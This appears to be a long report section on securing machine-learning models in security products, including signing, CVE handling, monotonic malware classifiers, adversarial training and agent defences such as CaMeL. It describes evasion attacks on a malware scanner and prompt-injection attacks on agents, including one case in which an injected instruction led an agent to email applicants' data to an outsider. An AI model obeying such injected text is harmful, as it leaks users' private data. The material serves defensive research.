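A digital signature shows that the holder of a secret key approved a file and that nobody has changed it since. Software companies sign their updates for this reason, and signing could protect models in the same way. Digregorio and colleagues cite Meiklejohn and others, who proposed cryptographic safeguards for models, and Jiang and others, who found that model hubs do too little to verify where models come from.

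A signature would reveal that someone had changed a constant in the model after release. But if an attacker had poisoned the training data, the vendor would unknowingly sign a backdoored model. Skylight's researchers didn't alter Cylance's model, so a signature on it would have stayed valid during their attack.

A signature also covers only what the signer included. Suppose the vendor signs the invented scanner's weights (2, 1 and −0.5) but not the configuration file that assigns each weight to a feature. An attacker edits that file so that "packed" and "familiar benign strings" change places. For the original malicious file, which is packed, makes three suspicious calls and has no familiar strings, the scanner now calculates

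z = 2·0 + 1·3 − 0.5·1 − 1 = 1.5

The score falls from 0.982 to 0.818, so the scanner releases the file, even though the signature on the weights is still valid. The vendor can prevent this by also signing the configuration, the feature extractor and the threshold. Customers then know who supplied everything that goes into a decision, but not whether the decisions are good.

### Good test results establish safe behaviour

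Suppose a model catches all 100,000 malicious files in a vendor's test. If its true miss rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^100,000, which is below 5% when p exceeds about 0.003%. The vendor can therefore be fairly confident that the miss rate is lower than that, as long as future files come from the same mix as the test files. Papernot (2018) points out in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* that almost all learning algorithms rely on this assumption and that adversaries deliberately break it.

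His example is an insurer's model that sorts people into high risk of cancer, high risk of diabetes and low risk. If the insurer gives it the records of a patient whose only problem is nearsightedness, the model will make an error because nobody has checked that the input is suitable.

For a model that keeps learning, Papernot suggests testing each update on held-out data and discarding the update if performance changes too much. He accepts that attackers can still make their changes gradually. If the limit were half a percentage point per update, 20 updates could lower accuracy by ten points undetected, unless the vendor also compared the model with a much older version.

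Test results are still a good estimate of how a model handles ordinary inputs. In the example, the 0.003% figure applies to malware whose authors have done nothing new to evade the model.

### A flaw can be located and patched

A flaw in conventional software is usually in a specific part of the code, and the Keras developers fixed theirs by changing how the loader checks files. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) write in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* that nobody knows which lines of code to change when crafted inputs can fool a model. They work at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which includes the CERT Coordination Center.

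The CERT Coordination Center wrote in its note on gradient descent that it knew of no specific practical solution. It recommended adversarial training, in which developers add crafted inputs to the training data. This makes attacks significantly harder but doesn't guarantee they will fail. Defences that only pre-process the input or hide the gradient stop working once the attacker knows about them.

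CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expects patches for models to be slow and incomplete, and to cost money or reduce performance. If a model adapts to each customer, one customer's copy may also have flaws that the others don't. CSET concludes that users will have to take over some of the security work that vendors do for other software.

CSET also argues that attacks on models tend to be brittle and fail often, which would make slow patching less dangerous. This may be true of stickers on a road, which have to work in changing light. The argument is less convincing for file scanners, because Skylight's strings worked on most of its malware samples without tailoring.

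Vendors can still correct particular mistakes. Cylance told the CERT Coordination Center that it had "fully remediated" its flaw, while the center expected attackers to find similar tricks. Both can be true if Cylance meant only the reported strings. Spring and colleagues note that Apple addressed a Face ID flaw (CVE-2019-8760) by "improving Face ID machine learning models".

### Reading a model costs its owner only intellectual property

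A stolen copy of a model can save a competitor the cost of training its own. An attacker can also use a copy to practise evasion, as Skylight's researchers did. Papernot argues that secrecy gives only limited protection, partly because an insider can leak the model. A vendor should therefore assume that attackers will eventually have a copy, though secrecy can still slow them down.

A model can also reveal its training data. Many models are more confident about examples they were trained on than about similar new ones, so someone with a copy may be able to work out whether a particular person's record was in the data. If the data came from a cancer clinic, that would reveal a diagnosis. Writing for CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, Lai and Spring conclude in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception* that a risk-neutral policy would restrict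 access to any model as tightly as access to its training data.

That policy would rule out publishing most models trained on private records, but it may be stricter than necessary if the developer used differential privacy. This method adds randomness to training to limit the influence of any one record. If D and D′ are two sets of training data that differ in one person's record, and S is any set of possible trained models, then

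P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε · P(training on D′ gives a model in S)

Under differential privacy with ε set to 0.1, including someone's record makes any result at most about 11% more likely. Papernot notes that such guarantees hold no matter what the attacker knows. For a model with this protection, or one trained on public data, intellectual property may be the main loss, provided nobody has a reason to fool the model.

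### Judging a model as a reference monitor

In a 1972 study for the US Air Force, James Anderson described a component called the reference monitor, which decides whether a program may access a piece of data. People can rely on it only if the system consults it on every access, nobody can tamper with it, and it is small enough to verify completely. A model that decides which files may run or which payments may go through serves a similar purpose, so Anderson's conditions are a useful test of how much a product can depend on the model.

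The code around the model determines whether the product always consults it. Papernot compares machine learning with Saltzer and Schroeder's security principles, one of which requires a system to check every access for authority. A scanner can meet this requirement by holding each file until the model has scored it, but products make exceptions. Cylance has an exception list, and in Stripe's example of a failed risk evaluation, the payment still goes through. Papernot would also apply the principle to the model itself, by controlling who can read it or see its predictions.

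Protection against tampering is harder to achieve. Papernot points out that a model can be only as secure as the system that hosts it, and ordinary file permissions can protect the stored parameters. But a company that trains on data from outsiders gives them some influence over the parameters, whereas only an administrator can change the list of permissions in a conventional access-control system. A vendor can come close to preventing tampering by controlling its training data and freezing the model before release. Even then, prompt injection may change how a language model applies its instructions without altering any file.

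Models fail the last condition most clearly. Cylance's network had about 1.86 million weights, and language models have billions. Papernot recommends keeping security mechanisms small and simple, but says this is often difficult in machine learning because many of the problems come from the training methods.

Even a small model can be hard to verify. The invented scanner has only three weights and a constant, so anyone can work out exactly what it does, but that doesn't show that its decisions are right. The designers of a reference monitor can compare it with a written policy, such as a list of who may read the payroll file. Nobody has an equally exact definition of malware, which is one reason vendors train models to recognise it.

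Developers can sometimes verify a narrower property. If none of the scanner's weights were negative, adding content to a file could never lower its score. One of the models in the 2019 evasion competition had a similar restriction, but contestants still evaded it. An attacker who can't lower the score by adding content can still pack or rewrite the program.

### Giving model flaws an identifier

Security teams track software flaws through the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system, which gives each flaw an identifier. Spring and colleagues explain that vulnerability scanners typically look up a product's version and report the CVEs that affect it. US federal agencies are in practice required to patch only flaws that have a CVE identifier. If a model flaw has no identifier, the people who could act on it may therefore never learn of it.

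Spring and colleagues imagined assigning a CVE to the gradient-descent flaw. Under the 2020 rules, a flaw in a shared design gets a single identifier if nobody can use the design securely. Otherwise, each product that uses it insecurely gets its own. The gradient-descent flaw would get a single identifier because nobody knows how to train a network this way so that crafted inputs can't fool it, whereas programmers know how to handle floating-point rounding errors safely. MD5, an algorithm for making short fingerprints of files, already had a CVE, which set a precedent.

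The flaw therefore seemed to qualify for a CVE identifier under the rules. Several analysts at the center disagreed, pointing out that nobody owns gradient descent, that attackers can't reach every model trained with it, and that many organisations have to fix known CVEs promptly but couldn't fix this one. They preferred to call it a weakness, the term for a general type of mistake that can occur in many products. Spring and colleagues made no final recommendation.

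They also considered giving CVE identifiers to individual trained models. Their example was a T-shirt that other researchers had made, with a pattern that stopped two object detectors from recognising the wearer as a person. A CVE for those detectors could include specific advice, such as switching to infrared cameras, because a pattern that works in infrared is harder to make. This seems more practical than assigning a CVE to an algorithm, since the advice would go to people who use a particular model. But every trained model known at the time was vulnerable to an attacker who understood its defences, so every new model would be released with an open CVE. Researchers might respond by sharing fewer models.

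### A severity score of zero

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates flaws from 0 to 10, based on how an attack works and how much damage it does. The CERT Coordination Center's notes on gradient descent and on Cylance both show a base score of 0, but only because the score was left blank. Both notes have a dash for every input to the score, whereas a real zero requires an analyst to enter "none" for the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. The center didn't consider the Cylance flaw harmless, since it wrote that attackers could use it to "easily and significantly" improve their malware's ability to evade detection.

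The empty field can still mislead people. In CERT/CC's index of notes, the Cylance flaw has a 0 in the same column as scores of 5.9, 6.3 and 7.8 for other products, so anyone who sorted the list by severity would find it at the bottom. Positive Technologies' *PT-2019-3396 · Cylance · Cylanceprotect* (2019) rates the same flaw 7.6, or high.

Spring and colleagues scored the gradient-descent flaw at 10.0, the maximum under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). CVSS scores are based on the reasonable worst case, so the researchers assumed a remote, automated attack that needed no login and could crash a car. They suspect the scoring system is at fault, because an algorithm has so many possible uses that at least one will be dangerous.

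### Practice in 2025 and 2026

CWE-1039, an entry in a separate catalogue of weaknesses, covers products that use machine learning or similar techniques to recognise complex inputs, such as images, but don't properly handle inputs that someone has altered to cause a wrong answer. GCVE's *CWE-1039*, which includes updates up to February 2026, lists three CVEs of this type.

| CVE | Product | What an attacker could do | CVSS score |
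|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2023-20071 | Cisco products that use the Snort detection engine | Get malicious content past the inspection of FTP file transfers | 5.8 |
| CVE-2025-26644 | Windows Hello, Microsoft's sign-in system | Impersonate a user on the device | 5.1 |
| CVE-2025-3578 | AiDex, an application with a chatbot | List other users' credentials and change accounts | 9.3 |

Only the Windows Hello flaw clearly fits the definition. Cisco attributes the Snort flaw to an error in the code that handles FTP and doesn't mention a learned model. The AiDex attacker misused the chatbot's prompt, and the high score reflects how much of the application the chatbot could reach.

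The Cylance bypass has no CVE, but CISA's *Cylance Antivirus Vulnerability* (2019) treated it as a vulnerability and directed users to the patch. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, assigned it an identifier.

According to Lai and Spring, CISA's general position is that AI is a type of software and that its developers must adopt identifiers such as CVEs. They also want companies to include models and their training data in software bills of materials, which are inventories of a product's components. They accept that crafted inputs are "practically different" from ordinary failures to check input, even if the idea is similar. But they consider such problems important mainly when the rest of the system is already secure, because an attacker who breaks into the system can change the model's output anyway. That priority makes sense for a model on a well-guarded server, but less sense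 for a file scanner, because adding text to a file is much easier than breaking into a computer.

The CVE program seems to be taking a narrower approach. Zafran, a security vendor, reports in *No CVE, No Problem* that the program formed an AI working group in August 2024. The group's early view was that a prompt injection that only gets past a detector generally shouldn't receive a CVE, while one that exposes personal data can. According to CVE Board minutes, the group's draft playbook covers prompt injection and flaws in loading models. The group told the board that most problems arise in applications that use models, not in the models themselves. NVIDIA likewise argues that a CVE for an individual model is usually "the wrong scope".

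Under this approach, an email that manipulates Microsoft's phishing agent into closing a real alert would generally not get a CVE. The Snort flaw has one, even though it also only lets malicious content past a detector. The difference seems to be that Cisco had faulty code to correct, so the CVE system is more likely to record fixable flaws than equally harmful ones without a clear fix.

The CVE Program also faced a surge of ordinary reports in 2026. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that it had published more than 67,000 CVEs that year by 18 September, and that CISA had proposed a framework to improve the quality of CVE records. The program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026) cover a July forum on using AI to find vulnerabilities, for which more than 700 people registered.

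In 2020, Spring and colleagues expected identifiers for trained models to add no more than several hundred CVEs a year, which would be under 1% of the 2026 total. But Hugging Face alone now hosts more than three million public models. If most of them can still be fooled, the CVE program couldn't give each one an identifier and would have to reserve identifiers for models whose decisions matter, such as those in security products.

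## Product designs that limit what a subverted model can decide

Vendors often can't patch a model's weaknesses the way they patch code, so much of the protection has to come from the product around the model. A vendor can limit the model's authority, train a model that is harder to fool, protect the model's file, separate a language model's instructions from the text it reads, and manage the model as software that changes.

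### Limiting the model's authority

The simplest limit is an independent rule that the model can't override. In the earlier calculation, such rules still stopped 80% of malware after an attacker took control of the model. Cylance's rules didn't provide this protection, because its model took precedence over them. The CERT Coordination Center advised Cylance's customers to add checks outside the product, in an email server, a web proxy or a network intrusion detector. An attacker who fools the scanner on a laptop then has to get the same file past a separate system.

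A hard limit restricts what a model can approve. For example, a payment company might cap each new account's spending at $500 a day, whatever the fraud model's score. An attacker who controls the score can then take at most $500 a day per account. The attacker can still open more accounts, though, and a real customer with a new account has to wait to buy a $900 laptop.

A scanner can restore a file it has quarantined, but it can't undo what malware did after being let through, which is a reason to require more confirmation of a "benign" verdict than of a "malicious" one. If a person gives that confirmation, they should judge the case before seeing the model's answer, because the analysts in Bono's trial missed far more malicious emails after seeing a wrong verdict. Reviewing cases this way takes up much of the time the model was supposed to save.

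Researchers have measured how well such limits work on agents, which can pay bills and send messages as well as give verdicts. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against instructions hidden in material such as emails and hotel reviews. A language model rewrote each instruction up to six times, using only the success rates of earlier versions. Against an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, these attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time with no defence and 7.7% of the time with Progent, which restricts the agent to tool calls that fit the user's request.

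With Progent, the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed fell by up to seven percentage points. An attacker can still try to make the agent take a harmful action that the limits allow. For example, if the user asked the agent to pay a bill, the agent needs permission to make payments, and the attacker may be able to change the account number.

### Training the classifier on attacks

In adversarial training, developers look for parameters θ that solve

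min over θ of E[ max over x′ in A(x) of L(f(θ, x′), y) ]

A(x) is the set of altered versions of x that an attacker could produce, and L is the loss, as before. For each training example, the developers find the altered version with the highest loss, then adjust θ to reduce that loss.

The result depends on whether A(x) matches what real attackers do. Evtimov and colleagues point out that most research allows only small changes to an input's pixels, while attackers of deployed products can rarely make such changes and have no reason to limit themselves to them. They conclude that the known defences give no guarantee against the most likely attacks.

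In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) measured the effect of something close to adversarial training on Android malware detectors. They trained the detectors on apps from 2021 and updated them every month with 400 newly labelled apps, chosen mostly because the detector was least certain about them. The simulated attacker had full knowledge of the model and could add up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps to each malicious one. One test left these modified apps out of the training data, and another included them. The table gives F1, the measure used in Bono's trial, on a scale from 0 to 100.

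| Detector | Detected malware that then evaded, no training on attacks | Same, with training on attacks | F1 without attacks | F1 under attack, with training on attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN (linear) | 100% | 100% | 30.5 | 0.0 |
| LightGBM (decision trees) | 100% | 80.7% | 38.1 | 9.1 |
| DeepDrebin (neural network) | 100% | 55.4% | 37.5 | 17.4 |
| DRMD (neural network) | 100% | 26.0% | 43.6 | 32.3 |
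| DeepSets (neural network) | 96.5% | 24.5% | 48.1 | 36.7 |
| MalSets (monotonic version of DeepSets) | 0% | 0% | 38.4 | 38.4 |

The comparison is rough because the two evasion columns average over time in slightly different ways. Training on attacks greatly helped some neural networks but did not help the linear model. This training also depends on analysts seeing the attacked apps. In another test, the attacker kept adding code to an app until the detector was so confident the app was harmless that it no longer selected it for labeling. The F1 of DeepSets then fell to 30.3.

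### Classifiers that added content can't fool

MalSets, in the last row, is a monotonic classifier, which means that raising any feature can only raise its score or leave it unchanged. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, proposed this for malware. In symbols,

if x ≤ x′ in every feature, then f(x) ≤ f(x′)

The invented scanner breaks this rule only because it gives familiar strings a negative weight. Without that weight, the original malicious file has a z of 4 even if its author adds five megabytes of familiar strings. Skylight's attack on Cylance only added text, so it would fail against a classifier that follows the rule.

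The guarantee holds only if attackers can't easily lower a feature's value. Incer and colleagues therefore reviewed about 200,000 features and dropped those that an attacker could easily both raise and lower, such as the internet addresses a program contacts. They kept imported functions, which are easier to add than to remove. About 100,000 features remained.

They reversed the code-signing feature so that it is 1 when a trusted company's signature is missing, which means that removing a signature raises the score. They assumed that malware authors couldn't obtain a trusted signature, and accepted only well-known signers with at least 100 harmless programs and no malicious ones in the data. That rule would exclude a company that criminals had just invented, but not a reputable company whose signing key they had stolen. Microsoft's monotonic models take the more cautious approach of ignoring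 certificates. Microsoft reports that criminals have impersonated registered businesses to get certificates, and that a version of the LockerGoga ransomware carried a signature from a trusted authority.

#### What the guarantee costs

A monotonic classifier can't treat anything as evidence that a file is harmless. If a harmless program contains every feature of a malicious one, the harmless program must score at least as high, so the classifier can't catch the malware without also flagging the harmless program. In tests on files from 2013 and 2014, the monotonic classifier of Incer and colleagues caught 61.9% of malware on average, compared with 74.6% for an ordinary classifier, with a false-alarm rate of about 1% for both. The gap ranged from 8 to 20 percentage points across the five test dates.

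A product can recover most of this loss by using both classifiers and flagging a file if either one does. One such pair caught about 73% of malware with 1.1% false alarms. The monotonic classifier alone caught 56%, so adding content can hide at most the other 17% from the pair. Suppose a fraction f of malware authors add content, and this always fools the ordinary classifier. The pair then catches 73 − 17f per cent of malware. An ordinary classifier that catches 74% when no one adds content would catch 74 − 74f per cent, so the pair does better once f exceeds 1/57, or about 2%.

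Microsoft added its first monotonic models to Defender's cloud service in late 2018 and had three in use when it described them in 2019. It says they detect less malware overall than its ordinary models, but gives no figure. By Microsoft's own count, which doesn't include false alarms, one of them blocked malware that nothing else in the product would have blocked on an average of 200,000 devices a month.

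Defender runs the monotonic models alongside the ordinary ones and combines their results with a further layer of models. The guarantee then holds only if the monotonic model can still get a file blocked when an ordinary model scores it as very safe. In the design by Incer and colleagues, it always can. Microsoft doesn't describe how Defender combines the results in enough detail to show whether it can there too.

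*Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (Chistyakov, Lobacheva and colleagues, 2018), a paper largely by Kaspersky researchers, applies the same principle to logs of what a program does. Each new line can raise the estimated probability that the program is malicious but never lower it. Malware therefore can't hide among harmless activity, and the scanner can block a program early because nothing later in the log could reverse the verdict.

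#### Reducing the cost

Herzog and colleagues changed how the model combines features so that making it monotonic reduces F1 less. An ordinary network adds up the features' contributions, so harmless features can cancel out malicious ones. Their model, MalSets, instead computes 200 values for each feature of an app and keeps the largest value in each position, so adding features can't lower any of these values. A last layer with no negative weights turns them into a score, which therefore can't fall either. Making MalSets monotonic lowered its F1 from 48.1 to 38.4, compared with a drop from 38.1 to 23.9 for an older tree-based design.

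MalSets also reads every feature instead of a fixed list of 10,000. With the fixed list, 32% of malicious apps had a harmless counterpart that contained all the same features. Reading every feature cut this to 3%.

Other researchers accept a narrower guarantee to keep more accuracy. The strongest insertion property in *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) covers additions to any or all of the main branches of a PDF's structure, but only for malicious PDFs. Monotonicity also constrains how the classifier scores harmless ones. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021) lets easily changed features influence doubtful cases but not reverse a confident verdict. If "confident" means a score of at least 0.98, the invented scanner's malicious file, at 0.982, would stay blocked no matter how many strings its author added.

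*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) proves that any classifier with this kind of robustness is equivalent to a monotonic one applied to suitably processed features. So if a good robust classifier exists, monotonicity itself need not reduce accuracy, but developers still have to find the right features.

None of this stops an attacker from removing evidence, for example by unpacking the malicious file in the invented scanner example. Herzog and colleagues did not test removing or disguising malicious code, and they note that monotonicity doesn't prevent poisoned training data. Monotonicity also makes false alarms harder to correct. If someone slips suspicious content into a harmless program, nothing the developer adds can bring the score back down.

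### Protecting the model file

A product can refuse formats that run code and accept only tensors, which blocks malicious pickles but not the other attacks on a model's folder. It can also pin the model by requesting one exact version instead of the latest. Pinning would have prevented the timing attack on Diffusers and kept users of the two trojan GGUF models from receiving the template with instructions to run a command. But a product with a pinned model also doesn't receive corrections until someone reviews and approves the new version.

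In 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a specification for signing models. The signer lists the model's files with a cryptographic hash of each, then signs the list. The list can include the configuration and tokenizer as well as the weights, so it would reveal the attack described earlier, in which someone swaps the invented scanner's feature names without changing its weights.

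The signature shows only who signed the files and that nobody has changed them since. A provenance record lists the data and code that went into the model, which helps a vendor that discovers a poisoned dataset find every affected model. The record can be wrong if the people or systems that write it are unreliable.

NVIDIA has signed models in its own catalogue since 2025, but signing helps only if the software that loads the model checks the signature. The loading steps described earlier for Hugging Face's Transformers library don't include this check. Signing would also have done little against the fake models on Hugging Face in 2026, because their users chose to trust unknown accounts, which can sign their own files.

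Isolated loading is a precaution in case a bad file gets through. The product loads the model in a separate process that has no network connection, no stored passwords and no right to change other files. The rest of the product sends this process an input and receives only a score. This should prevent credential theft like that in the July break-in at Hugging Face. Lai and Spring add that software for reading model files should be written in memory-safe languages, which rule out many of the errors that let a malformed file take over a program.

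Isolation adds some delay and engineering work, and it doesn't stop a backdoored model from returning false scores.

### Keeping instructions apart from untrusted text

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, protects a language-model agent without trying to recognise injections. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. One language model, the planner, sees the user's request and a description of the available tools, and writes a Python program to carry out the request. It never sees the emails, files or web pages involved. A second, quarantined model reads those but can't use tools. An interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from. It can also check every tool call against a policy, such as one that forbids sending private data to people who aren't allowed to read it.

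Suppose a user asks the agent to send a colleague a summary of meeting notes. The program fetches the notes, has the quarantined model summarise them, and sends the result to the colleague. If the notes contain an instruction to email a stranger, the planner never reads it and the program has no step that would carry it out, although the injected instruction can still make the summary wrong.

That remaining weakness matters a great deal in products that judge text. The program might ask the quarantined model for a verdict on a reported email and close the alert if the answer is "harmless". An injection that produces this answer closes the alert without changing the program. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering and don't count it as a breach of CaMeL's guarantee. A policy could forbid closing an alert on the basis of the email's text, but then the agent could no longer do its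 job. CaMeL therefore protects an agent with many tools better than it protects a judge with two possible answers.

#### Attack and task figures

Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom helped design CaMeL, tested teams of agents in which one agent hands tasks to others, running 949 attack cases on each of five models. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. For GPT-4.1, the rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5%. For GPT-5.5, it was zero even without CaMeL, which the researchers say may reflect the particular attacks tested rather than general immunity.

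Every attack that still succeeded crossed from one agent to another. In a demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack, and the applicant database contained an injection. The agents that fetched and summarised the data correctly treated it as untrusted. But the coordinating agent put the summary into its instructions to the agent that sends messages. That agent's planner treated the injection as part of those instructions, and the agent emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

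The researchers' revised version, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that contains data from a tool. None of the attacks succeeded against it. With 949 cases per model, that result is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%.

Using CaMeL on each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points on 112 tasks from a benchmark for teams of agents, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by 0.85 for the strongest two. Completion rates fall partly because the planner has to write code for handling a tool's output before seeing any. *ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL significantly slower than simple filters, because the programs it writes are long. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticizes CaMeL's use of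 Python, whose flexibility makes it hard to prove in advance where data can go, and suggests a more restricted language.

#### Filters and later designs

Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective of their ten defences overall, but it also caused the largest drop in ordinary tasks completed on four of the five models. Filters that detect injected text did much worse once the attacker could adapt. PIGuard stopped every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the adapted attacks succeeded. It also reduced ordinary task completion by at least a quarter, because it removed text that the agent needed.

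DRIFT limits the agent to a plan but also uses a language model to judge whether text conflicts with the user's task. On GPT-4o-mini, adapted attacks raised the success rate against it from 2.6% to 6.4%. ROPE has a narrower rule, which allows a sensitive value, such as the account that receives a payment, only if the value can be traced back to the user. It lowered performance on ordinary work by at most seven points. Some of the researchers who ran this comparison also designed ROPE, so an independent test would be useful.

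How the user phrases a request also affects the risk. With no defence, fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user left the choice of action to outside text, for example by asking the agent to do everything on an online to-do list. For two more specific kinds of request, the rates were 63.9% and 43.3%. Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept all three rates at or below 11%. Progent and DRIFT did so partly by giving the agent read-only access on many of the open-ended tasks, which also prevents it from doing the items on the list.

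### Managing a model as software that changes

A model can get worse without any attack, because the files it classifies change over time. Incer and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on data up to March 2013, and at first it wrongly flagged 0.9% of harmless files. On files from February 2014, it wrongly flagged 9.6% of the harmless ones and caught 58% of the malware. A classifier retrained just before that test caught 69% of the malware and wrongly flagged 1.05% of the harmless files.

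Vendors therefore have to replace their models regularly, and each replacement is a chance for an attacker to slip in an altered one. Several ordinary software practices reduce the risk. For example, the vendor can keep a set of test files with known scores and run them through every installed copy. This would reveal the change to the invented scanner's constant, because that change lowers every score. It would not reveal the trigger unless a test file happened to contain it.

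A drift alarm compares the model's daily results with their usual range. Suppose the scanner normally blocks 2% of 10,000 files a day, or 200. If the files are independent, the daily count varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 14 (√(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98)). A drop to 120 would be obvious, but a trigger that releases a single malicious file changes the count by only one, which is too little to notice.

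In a staged release, the vendor gives a new model to a small share of customers first and watches the results. This limits the harm from a visibly broken model, though a backdoor can stay inactive until the release is complete. Staging also delays urgent fixes. Cylance began patching Skylight's bypass three days after learning of it, and each extra day of testing would have left customers exposed to a published attack.

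Evtimov and colleagues found that models are slow to replace. Some systems compare a model's new outputs with stored ones, so the old version has to keep running, with its known weaknesses, until the new one has produced enough data. The researchers recommend leaving the model unchanged and putting separate filters in front of it, which engineers can update quickly when a new attack appears. For language models, PIGuard's results suggest that such a filter needs testing against attackers who adapt to it.

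If a model update goes wrong, the vendor can roll back to the previous model, though this also restores any weaknesses that model had. If each log entry records the model's version, the input's hash, the score, the threshold and the action, the vendor can later find every file that an altered model let through and scan it again.

### Measures against routes

The table compares the five kinds of measure with the main routes from control of a model to control of a decision. "Malicious file" means a model file that runs code.

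| Measure | Crafted input | Injected text | Altered model | Malicious file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited authority | Helps if another check catches the input | Blocks forbidden actions, but not a wrong verdict | Limits the damage if the other checks are intact | Helps only if the limits run outside the reach of the code |
| Hardened classifier | Monotonic models stop added content, and training on attacks makes evasion harder | Little help for a language model that judges text | No protection | No protection |
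| Protected file | No protection | Signing can reveal an altered chat template | Reveals changes made after signing, but not poisoned training | Restricted formats and isolation stop most of the harm |
| Separated instructions | No protection | Stops new actions, but not a wrong verdict | No protection | No protection |
| Managed releases | Speeds up correction | Speeds up correction | Finds broad changes, but usually not triggers | Limits how many machines load the file |

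### What laws and standards require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers must take measures, where appropriate, against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. The article mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust, but it doesn't prescribe particular techniques.

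The main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

Many security products fall outside the EU AI Act's high-risk category. In the Act's list of high-risk uses, the entry on credit scoring exempts fraud detection, and the entry on biometric identification excludes systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity. The preamble says that components used solely for cybersecurity shouldn't count as safety components. The Act therefore places fewer requirements on a malware scanner than on a model that decides who gets a loan.

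In the United States, NIST's guidance is voluntary for private companies. In August 2025 the agency proposed AI "overlays" for SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. An overlay selects existing controls and adapts them to one kind of system, such as a predictive model or an AI agent.

### Whether ordinary defence in depth is enough

Lai and Spring argue that defence in depth "certainly applies to AI software" and that developers should start with existing practices. When Endgame announced its evasion contest, it similarly wrote that an attacker who works hard enough can get around any single component, whether or not it uses machine learning. Years of research on models' own defences also give this view some support. Evtimov and colleagues wrote in 2020 that such defences had not substantially improved the security of real systems.

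Ordinary security practices work well against malicious files and stolen administrator accounts. They work less well when the attacker only has to supply an input, because one input may fool several detectors. The filters in the *AutoDojo* tests were extra layers of defense, and several of them looked strong only until the attacks adapted.

Monotonic classifiers and CaMeL each rule out one kind of attack even when the attacker knows exactly how the defence works, provided the developers have chosen the features or written the interpreter correctly. Another detector would not offer that guarantee. However, the excluded attacks are narrow, and monotonic classifiers lose enough accuracy, and CaMeL leaves enough tasks unfinished, that few vendors would rely on either alone. Microsoft's arrangement is a reasonable compromise, since the company lists monotonic models as one part of one of Defender's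 many engines.

The CERT Coordination Center recommends both adversarial training and standard defence in depth for models that face hostile inputs. In practice, different people handle each one. A company that buys a scanner usually can't retrain its model or change its features, but it can decide whether a "benign" verdict is enough to release a file.
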